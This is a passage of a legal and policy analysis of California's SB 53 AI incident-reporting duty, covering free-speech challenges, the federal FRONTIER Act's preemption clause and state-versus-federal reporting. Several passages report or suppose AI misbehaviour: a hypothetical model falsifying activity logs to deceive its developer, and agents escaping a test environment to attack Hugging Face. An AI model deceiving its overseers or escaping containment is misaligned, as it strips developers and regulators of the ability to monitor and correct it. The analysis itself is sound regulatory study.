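*xAI v. Bonta* is the only one of these cases that concerns AI developers. AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, claiming that the law compelled speech, took xAI's trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague.

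Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law on 5 March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

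xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December. California argued that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported the state. Its lawyers argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products, according to the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

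That argument fits AB 2013 better than SB 53, because consumers can read a published training summary but will never see an incident report. Even so, the case shows how hard it may be to challenge SB 53 early. xAI brought its speech claim "as applied", meaning it objected to what the law required of xAI in particular. A developer with no incident to report would have little except hypotheticals to support such a claim.

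A developer could instead challenge the reporting duty "on its face", meaning in all its applications, but it would have to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. X Corp. met this standard because every report in its case raised the same problem. Incident reports vary much more, from a death caused by a stolen model to a model that misled its engineers.

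### Facts and judgments in an SB 53 report

Three of the four items in a report are plain facts about the developer's own product: the date, the description, and whether the incident arose from internal use. The disputed item would be the fourth, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The table compares these items with two other SB 53 duties.

| What the developer must provide | Type of information | Closest comparison | Risk that a court blocks it |
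|---|---|---|---|
| Date, description, internal use | Facts about its own product | Direct emissions, allowed for now | Low |
| Reasons the event qualifies, when someone has been hurt | Facts and a legal category | Direct emissions | Fairly low |
| Reasons the event qualifies, when a model has deceived its developer | Facts and a judgment about future risk | Climate risk reports, blocked for now | Moderate |
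| Confidential summaries of internal risk assessments | Mostly forecasts | Children's risk assessments, blocked | Moderate |
| Published safety framework | Forecasts and policy choices | Climate risk reports | Highest |

If a model injures someone after its developer has lost control of it, the developer's reasons for classifying the event as a reportable incident add little to the description of what happened. The developer matches the facts to a legal definition, much as a taxpayer does when claiming a deduction. It may have to decide whether the loss of control caused the injury, but investigators routinely answer questions like that.

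Deception by a model is a harder case. It counts as an incident only if the model's behavior shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and experts could disagree about whether falsified logs show that. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller. Scientists disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer, so the warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial. Alder could make the same argument about a statement that its model had made a catastrophe more likely.

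California could answer that a developer has nothing to report unless it discovers such an incident. If Alder's engineers honestly concluded that the falsified logs did not raise the risk, Alder would never have to say otherwise. But the Attorney General might later disagree and seek a penalty, so a cautious company might file a report that contradicted its own view of the science. The free speech claim is most persuasive in that situation.

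The label "critical safety incident" could also be a problem. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down part of a rule on minerals that finance wars in central Africa, because it required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court thought this made them confess to having blood on their hands, but it left in place the duty to investigate and report. "Critical safety incident" carries much less moral weight, and OES does not publish the statement that uses it.

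The climate ruling gives challengers one more argument, because SB 53 covers harm done by a developer's customers. If a customer used Alder's model to make a weapon, Alder would have to report something another person did. But the court was concerned about requiring companies to report suppliers' emissions partly because they would have to gather data from many outsiders or rely on estimates. SB 53 applies only to incidents the developer has discovered, so Alder would report what it already knew about the use of its own product.

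OES could remove much of the difficulty with a form that lets developers tick the statutory category and state the supporting facts, and that includes a statement that a report is not an admission. The Consumer Product Safety Commission already lets companies deny in their reports that the product is defective.

### Does confidentiality help?

A confidential report does less damage to a speaker than a public one. In the X Corp. case, the Attorney General had to publish the reports, and Smith took into account the criticism that companies would attract however they answered. SB 53 reports, by contrast, are exempt from the public records law. Before sharing one with other officials, OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

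The best precedent for California on this point comes from outside the Ninth Circuit. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to filing lists of its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the company had to speak only to the agency, not the public.

However, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the Attorney General the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally posted many of the filings online. The case concerned freedom of association, and a developer that reports an accident does not expose its supporters. The ruling still gives OES a good reason to guard its reports carefully, since a leak could become evidence in a lawsuit.

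Confidentiality makes SB 53 easier on companies, but it could also lead a court to apply strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit treated emissions figures as commercial speech because they help investors decide where to put their money. Incident reports do not go to investors or customers, so they look less like commercial speech than published reports would.

### Reports that nobody thinks of as speech

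Companies already send the federal government many similar reports. Drug makers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, the same period SB 53 allows. Carmakers have five working days to report safety defects. Companies that sell consumer goods must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning facts that reasonably support the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect.

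That last duty is close to SB 53's because it also requires a company to judge the risk from its own product. If every such requirement were treated as compelled opinion, much of American product safety law would be open to First Amendment challenge, and judges would be reluctant to reach that result. In a 2018 case that California lost over notices at pregnancy centers, the Supreme Court said it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

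Companies have rarely challenged these duties, so long acceptance doesn't prove that the duties are constitutional. AI is also a more political subject than car brakes, and SB 53 is less than two years old. But in 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report price increases, and the reasons for them, to a state agency. Drug prices are politically contested too, and a company's reasons for raising them are more open to argument than the date of an accident.

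### If the safety framework fell

The framework that large developers must publish is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than the reporting duty. In it, a company must explain how it decides whether a model might cause a catastrophe, what it will do about the danger, and how it manages that work. These are public statements of forecasts and policy choices, and a challenger would compare them with SB 261's climate risk reports.

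California could reply that the companies choose the content of their own frameworks, that the frameworks cover how they handle their own products, and that several of them published such documents before any law required it. The last point is weaker than it looks, because California made a similar argument in the X Corp. case, that the company only had to report policies it already had, and the court was not persuaded.

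If a court struck down the framework requirement, the reporting duty would probably survive. California courts sever an invalid provision if the rest of the law makes grammatical sense without it, still works, and is something the Legislature would have enacted anyway. Incident reporting has its own section of the code. OES can receive and review a report whether or not the developer has published a framework, and the Legislature made separate findings about the value of timely reports. SB 53 also has a severability clause, which normally leads California courts to keep the valid parts of a law, as Smith noted.

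Despite the severability clause, developers could spend months uncertain whether a ruling against the framework had also ended their duty to report. SB 253 has one too, but the Ninth Circuit still left the trial court to decide whether direct emissions reporting can stand without the part that is likely unconstitutional.

A court could also strike down only the requirement to give reasons, in which case California would lose very little. A developer would still have to decide whether an event qualified, in order to know whether to report it, but it could send OES the date and the facts and leave the state to classify the event.

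### The case on each side

A well-advised challenger would attack the deception category rather than the death and injury categories. It would argue that the state forces a company to accuse its own product of deception, in the state's words, on a question scientists dispute, and threatens a fine if the company disagrees. The report proposes no transaction and does not go to customers, so the commercial speech tests do not apply. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why voluntary reporting would not be enough. SB 53 "encourages" voluntary reports about less powerful models, and in the climate cases the Ninth Circuit named voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative.

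The state would describe the report as a short factual notice about a dangerous product, sent in confidence to the people who handle emergencies. It could also defend the duty under strict scrutiny, which was not a realistic option for emissions reports. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as a government interest can be. Nobody outside Alder can estimate what its model did to the company's internal logs, whereas California could estimate a company's emissions itself. The state could also cite the Legislature's finding about inconsistent voluntary disclosure.

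California has the stronger case for requiring factual information and reports of injury. The deception category is a closer question, and the outcome could depend on evidence the state doesn't have yet. In the climate case, the judges relied on studies showing that reporting worked, and they rejected one of the state's three justifications because the record did not support it. There are no comparable studies of AI incident reports.

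No court has decided whether a confidential report to a safety agency is commercial speech or falls under a more lenient rule. Courts also have not decided whether a company that classifies its own accident under a legal definition is stating a fact or an opinion. The Ninth Circuit declined to rule on *Zauderer* in November, so it is still unclear which of the more lenient tests would apply. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois.

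### A federal report would face the same objection

The First Amendment limits Congress and federal agencies as much as it limits California. If a federal rule required Alder to report that its model had made a catastrophe more likely, Alder could object to that statement on the same grounds. If OES designated that rule, the designation would change who receives the report, but Alder would still be compelled to make it.

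California might argue that a developer gives up its free speech objection when it declares that it will follow the federal standard. That argument would be weak because the developer's only alternative is another compulsory report. It would be weak even when the federal standard is voluntary guidance, because California can enforce that guidance against a developer that has opted in.

The content of the federal standard would matter more than its source. If OES accepted a federal form that asked only for facts as substantially equivalent, developers with a free speech objection could use that form to avoid the contested item. A federal form that asked for root causes and lessons learned would be more useful to regulators but easier to challenge in court.

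Companies that want a single national reporting system have a reason to be careful about making the free speech claim. A ruling that incident reports are compelled opinion would help them against three state laws, but their competitors could cite it against any federal rule that replaced those laws.

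## Preemption bills in Congress, from moratorium to federal floor

Congress could displace state reporting duties by statute, which the executive order and the agencies cannot do on their own. It has not passed such a law, but the proposals have changed greatly since 2025. The first would have banned state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The latest would create a federal reporting duty and let more protective state laws stand. California's SB 53 might still lose its reporting duty under that version, because it allows 15 days to report and the leading federal bill allows 72 hours.

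### From a ten-year ban to a three-year one

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill that the Senate could pass by simple majority. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

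The White House tried again on 20 March 2026 with the legislative framework that the December executive order had requested, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The limit on penalties would barely affect SB 53, which penalizes developers for failing to report incidents, not for harm their customers cause. The ban on regulating development could end the reporting duty if Congress treated a duty to report accidents as regulation of development.

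Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call that the 269-page draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would impose federal transparency and incident-reporting duties that LawAI considered similar to those in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

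Under the draft, state attorneys general would also share enforcement with the federal Attorney General and could opt in to receive companies' non-public information, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The fact sheet compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act.

The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

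### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers report

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced the draft's frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, pay for audits and report incidents. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

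The reporting duty would apply to every developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 uses. Developers would report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each report would include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it arose from internal use, and anything else the Under Secretary required by regulation.

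| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | OES | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Only if someone dies or is injured | Always |
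| Loss of control | Only if someone dies or is injured | Always |
| Deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day, any frontier developer |
| Who can sue | California Attorney General | U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |

The federal duty would be stricter than California's on almost every point. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours, because the company's agents had escaped their test environment. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so companies could argue over whether minor escapes count.

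The bill is unclear about reporting in emergencies. Its 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, so a developer that had warned the police might claim that it did not have to report to the Under Secretary. SB 53 is similarly unclear about reports to OES. The ambiguity in the federal bill would also affect the states, because their attorneys general could opt in only to reports submitted to the Under Secretary.

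A state attorney general who opted in could also sue for federal penalties after notifying federal officials. If the U.S. Attorney General sued first, the state could not bring its own case over the same violation. If the state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case. California would therefore depend on the Justice Department's choices even when its own attorney general was willing to sue.

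### Which state laws would the bill block?

Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or disclosure about catastrophic risk. SB 53's duty to report to OES falls squarely under incident reporting.

The clause is broader than the federal duties. The bill requires reports only from frontier developers, but its ban on state obligations protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except companies that only deploy one. The incident reporting area also begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without mentioning frontier models or catastrophe.

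If a state required makers of diagnostic software to report dangerous misdiagnoses to its health department, a small company could argue that Section 9(b) blocked the rule, even though the company would owe no federal report. The state could answer that the area's heading refers to "frontier AI" and that its examples mostly concern serious dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that drafting flaws might extend the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers.

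#### Does "new" spare SB 53?

The bill does not define "new". California's best reading is that an obligation is new if a state imposes it after the bill becomes law. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act would then survive, because the three legislatures had already passed them. The word "enforce" would still have a purpose, since it would stop a state from enforcing a law passed in defiance of the ban.

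A developer would read "new" to mean additional to what other law already requires. On that reading, SB 53 imposes a new obligation whenever it requires a report to OES that no federal law requires. Only state rules that repeat existing duties would then escape preemption, such as a law that makes a breach of the federal reporting rule also a state violation.

The sponsors evidently had the existing laws in mind. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But the summary is not part of the bill, and many federal judges give such documents little weight. California couldn't count on a presumption against preemption either. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court refused to apply one where Congress had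 written an express preemption clause.

California's reading of the words is more natural, although the developers explain their purpose better. A court could reasonably side with either, so companies would probably spend the first years of a national standard litigating whether the state laws still applied. The sponsors could settle the question by deleting "new" or adding a cutoff date.

Even if California won, Section 9(b) would block new obligations, such as an extension of SB 53 to losses of control that injure nobody, which Newsom has recommended. It would also block any extra reporting requirements that New York's office adopted by regulation, and Doug Fiefia's reporting bill in Utah if it were not enacted before the federal law.

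#### A period with no one to report to

Section 9 has no start date, so it would ordinarily take effect when the President signs the bill. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel through which developers would have to submit their reports. Until it opened, developers could argue that they had no way to comply.

If the President signed the bill on 1 June 2027, the channel might not open until 28 November. Suppose Alder discovered in July that its model had been falsifying activity logs. If Section 9(b) had displaced the three state duties, Alder might not have to tell any government until the channel opened. Only an incident that put lives at imminent risk would clearly require an earlier report, because the 24-hour call to law enforcement doesn't depend on the channel.

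Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this timing and to the lack of an expiry date, which the June draft had set at three years. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready", according to a copy of the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. Congress could do that with one sentence delaying preemption until the channel opens.

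The June draft and the July bill are easy to confuse. Keith reported that Fiefia, at a panel on 1 December, criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act". The July bill as introduced has no three-year limit, so its preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

### Trahan's change to a floor

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that replaces the ban in Section 9(b) with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast reported the change.

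*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that further changes to the bill would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might advance the bill without him.

Until Trahan publishes the text, the July version is the best guide to the federal reporting duty and the November summary the best guide to preemption. The table applies that duty to SB 53 under three kinds of preemption clause. The first row assumes a court reads "new" to include laws already in force.

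| Type of federal law | Does California's 15-day duty survive? | Could OES designate the federal duty? | Who judges whether state law is more protective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No | It would serve no purpose | Nobody, because the answer would not matter |
| Floor | Probably not | Only if the state duty survives | Unsettled; courts, unless Congress assigns the task to an agency |
| No preemption | Yes | Yes, the July text would probably qualify | Nobody, although OES would apply its own test |

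#### Under a ceiling

California could not fine Alder for failing to report to OES, so there would be no state duty for a designated federal standard to satisfy. In a dispute, a court would decide whether Section 9(b) covered the state duty and would have no reason to compare the two laws' strength.

The state would still receive information if its attorney general opted in. Alder's report on the falsified logs would reach the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and the attorney general could then obtain it. The attorney general might learn of more incidents than SB 53 now requires companies to report, because the federal definition is wider. OES would have no right to the reports. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would set the procedures for sending reports to states and would have to limit access to people with a specific need to know.

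#### Under a floor

SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on the deadline, the definition of an incident, the maximum penalty and the range of companies that can be fined. A clause that displaced weaker state laws would probably displace SB 53's reporting duty, and any expansion of the federal duty would widen the gap.

California could argue that a judge should compare how well the public is protected with and without the state law. Under that comparison, reporting to both governments protects Californians more than reporting only to the federal government, because the state's emergency office receives the reports directly. That is a sensible reading of "more protective", but it would let almost any duplicate state reporting requirement survive. A court might doubt that Congress wanted that result from a bill meant to limit duplication.

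New York and Illinois would have a better chance, since their deadlines are already 72 hours. But their definitions of an incident are as narrow as California's, and the November summary, as reported, does not explain what happens to a state law that matches the federal one on some points and falls short on others.

Congress could borrow from federal health privacy law, which preserves state rules that are "more stringent" and defines that phrase in detail. It could also let the Under Secretary decide, which would be faster than litigation but would give a federal appointee control over state law. Without either provision, the question would reach a court when a developer sued California, or when the California Attorney General sought a fine and the developer raised preemption as a defense.

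The floor also conflicts with the equivalence clause. OES would have to find the federal duty "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's in order to designate it, while California would have to show that its own duty was more protective to save it from preemption. Both could be true if the difference were small, but a developer would quote OES's finding in court as an admission. OES would therefore have a reason to refuse the designation, even though it would spare companies a second report.

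The main advantage of a floor for California is that the Legislature could respond by shortening the state deadline to 48 hours and widening the definition. A ceiling would block both changes.

#### Under a federal duty with no preemption

If Congress adopted the federal reporting duty and let states keep theirs, Alder would report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours and to OES by day 15. Congress would need to say explicitly that the state duties remain in force, because a court could otherwise infer preemption from the federal reporting scheme, as the Supreme Court did in *Locke*. The provision letting state attorneys general receive the federal reports would not be enough to show that Congress meant to keep the state duties, since a court could read it as a substitute for separate state reports.

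The Legislature wrote the equivalence clause for this outcome. The July duty would probably be the first federal text to qualify, because it has a shorter deadline and a wider definition and is clearly meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Once OES designated it, Alder could file a single federal report, and the attorney general's opt-in could supply the copy that SB 53 does not guarantee.

OES would first have to settle whether a developer that had warned the police still owed the Under Secretary a report, and how to handle differences in coverage. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If the federal threshold rose above California's, some companies with duties to OES would no longer have a federal duty, and OES would have to consider whether to continue the designation.

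### State laws that apply to everyone

The July bill preserves four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers"
- rules on the use or deployment of AI, including consumer protection and privacy laws, as long as they impose no substantive duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models
- laws protecting minors from harms caused by AI
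- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI

None of these would preserve SB 53's reporting duty, which applies only to AI developers. Utah's bill would have lost its incident reporting requirement but kept its child protection plans.

The first exception could preserve lawsuits like California's against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and that it violated the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses of every kind. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

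News accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53. The complaint could still cite the act, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. But California would struggle to prove that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not reporting the Hugging Face attack after state officials had said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

Both claims should survive Section 9. Public nuisance and unfair competition law do not target AI developers, and a duty to secure tests is not transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The remedy could be more contentious. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. An injunction requiring stronger isolation of test systems would fall outside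 those three areas. If the court instead ordered OpenAI to report every future escape to the state, the company could argue that the order was a new reporting obligation on an AI developer. California would reply that the bill protects its authority to enforce general laws, which ordinarily includes asking for an effective remedy.

The case also shows why a general law is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that the company refused to give investigators "detailed information about the full universe of incidents". OpenAI had told them that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued. An attorney general can demand documents only after learning of something to investigate, and here Hugging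 Face itself had disclosed the attack.

Alabama's attorney general took a similar route in August, subpoenaing OpenAI to find out whether it had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He had also joined a multistate letter demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the attack until it could run them responsibly. OpenAI might argue that such a demand falls under the exception for consumer protection laws, which does not cover developers' duties regarding model evaluation. Alabama could instead rely on the exception for generally applicable laws, which has no such limit.

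The exceptions also limit only Section 9, because they begin "Nothing in this section". A developer could still argue that a state injunction obstructed the federal system for auditing models or suspending dangerous ones. The saving clauses that Washington State relied on in *Locke* failed for a similar reason. Congress could reduce the risk by writing "Nothing in this Act" instead, although courts have sometimes found a conflict despite broad saving clauses.

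### The bill's chances after the elections

Congress will almost certainly not pass H.R. 9925 in its present form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees the day it was introduced. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Trahan would then have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, and the committees would start again.

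The next Congress will be more receptive to a federal floor. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that House members from both parties have formed a caucus to help write AI bills. Trahan could probably get a floor through the House without Obernolte.

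Getting the bill through the Senate and past the President is harder. Ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted on the override, it would take 290 votes in the House, including at least 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The November version would add requirements and drop the ban on stronger state laws, moving it further from the White House's March framework.

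Trump might accept a federal reporting duty, since his officials have told companies to report incidents immediately. He would probably want firmer limits on the states in return, and Trahan's party now has less reason to offer them. A compromise might pair the 72-hour duty with a ceiling on incident reporting alone, leaving states free to regulate transparency and audits. That would suit companies that dislike filing several reports on one accident, but it would remove the state duty that this Congress came closest to duplicating.

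New York's and Illinois's reporting duties take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins, so any bill introduced in that Congress will have to deal with three state systems already in operation.

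## The case for one federal channel and the case for state channels

Any federal bill on AI incidents has to name an office to receive the reports and decide whether states may require their own. Industry groups and the administration want one national standard, and their arguments also support a single federal recipient. Many state lawmakers and consumer groups want Congress to set a minimum and let states require more.

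### What a single federal recipient would offer

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. He spoke on the same 1 December panel as Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker. According to Keith, Schruers complained that some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they could use to do it. He also feared that states would define AI products differently. He said small businesses would suffer most and some services might leave states where compliance became too hard.

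Schruers said "the real question" was whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not", and did not defend preemption for its own sake. Trump used stronger language in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in WLF 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's blog). Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter sent in January, asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting framework, and called the growing fragmentation a threat to national security.

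These arguments apply only loosely to incident reporting. The age verification laws impose conflicting requirements on companies, whereas a developer can satisfy California, New York and Illinois with one early report. Small businesses rarely train frontier models. Temporarily preempting state reporting duties without a federal replacement would leave developers with nobody to report to.

Three other arguments suit incident reports better. One is federal expertise. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued in 2025 that national bodies have sensitive information and security skills that states lack. A state may need both to understand a short notice, though not to receive one. If Alder reported that its model had escaped through an unknown software flaw, the National Security Agency might know whether a foreign government was already using the same flaw, but OES probably would not.

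A federal office could also warn every state at once, which matters because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco can attack a company in Ohio within minutes. The office would have less of an advantage in spotting patterns across developers, because SB 53 already requires every frontier developer to report to OES, wherever the incident happens.

The last argument for a single federal channel is secrecy. A report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. California's accidental publication of charity filings makes that a reasonable worry, although a single federal store of reports would also attract hackers. In 2015 the federal Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people.

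Congress could write one form with one deadline and have developers send it to a federal office and any state that wanted it, much as New York's law requires a copy of a federal report. This would keep the rules uniform and add almost no cost. The case for keeping states out therefore depends on secrecy, and on the possibility that companies write more frankly to an office that cannot fine them.

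The case for one federal channel also depends on a federal office that does not yet exist. CAISI has no permanent head, and the Super Intelligence Force was still designing its reporting process in the fall. At the December panel, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), questioned whether federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

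In November 2025, while Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government from 2026 through 2035. Of that, $39 billion would come from cheaper procurement. Broadband Breakfast reported that the other $561 billion is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects from faster adoption of AI.

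The tax figure assumes that state laws would slow the spread of AI, that preemption would remove the delay, that faster adoption would raise productivity, and that the resulting growth would produce the tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast noted that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own and that the figure is not an independent estimate. Small changes to those assumptions would change the figure a great deal. In another CCIA article, Wagener estimated savings of at most $269 billion over a decade, with more for procurement ($65 billion) and much less for tax (up to $204 billion) than in the estimate above.

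S&P Global (2025) described the estimate as the saving from a ten-year pause on state rules, so it also does not measure the benefit of a federal reporting channel. A pause would lift duties from companies, but a federal channel would replace state duties with a federal one, and the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would be stricter than California's.

Very little of the $600 billion could come from incident reporting. If ten developers each spent $1.9 million a year to report to all 50 states, the rough figures used for the interstate commerce challenge, they would spend $190 million over ten years, about 0.03 percent of CCIA's total. If they deducted that cost from profits taxed at 21 percent, the Treasury would lose only about $40 million, less than one ten-thousandth of the estimate. A federal channel would save less than that, because developers would still have to find and assess their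 incidents.

CCIA could answer that state duties cause harm by slowing the release of new models. But SB 53's reporting duty gives California no power to delay a release, and it applies only to companies at the frontier. A hospital or bank deciding whether to adopt AI has little reason to care how many offices receive a report of an accident at Alder. Laws that regulate the hospital or bank directly could plausibly slow adoption, and a few of the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 may do so.

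### Why state lawmakers want to keep their own

Fiefia told the panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and called them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could guide federal lawmakers. In June, 203 state lawmakers made a similar case in a letter opposing the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act draft. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to Senator Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the lawmakers warned that the draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers at a moment of rapid technological transformation."

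More than 130 organizations also wrote to Congress that month, urging it to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress*, 2026).

The lawmakers' letter lists harm to children, workers, artists and consumers, but few of those harms would count as critical safety incidents. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which would make most frontier AI incidents a federal responsibility, but his Utah bill would have required reports to the state. The two positions are consistent if he sees state reporting as temporary protection until Congress acts, and his remark that "three years is a lifetime in AI" suggests he doubts Congress will act soon.

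There is fairly good evidence that states can revise their laws faster. New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, and Colorado replaced its AI law before anyone had to comply with it. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies still have no final rule to follow. California will be slower than its defenders might hope, because its definition of an incident is in the statute and OES cannot widen it on its own. A bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the Hugging Face attack, though the Legislature could make it effective at once with a two-thirds vote.

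States also provide a second enforcer. If the Justice Department chose not to pursue a developer that had hidden an accident, a state attorney general with a separate statute could still sue, and Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI suggests that California would be willing to. But one mistake can then bring several penalties, which may make companies' lawyers more guarded about what goes into a report.

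Butler's position is closer to Schruers's than their organizations' lobbying suggests. Butler wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them in national law, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way. Developers would then have the common standard that Schruers asks for. The two would still disagree about what should happen when a state decides that the national standard has fallen behind. LawAI has published an argument for settling that question by dividing authority between the states and the federal government through an iterative process lasting years.

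### Is California's standard worth copying?

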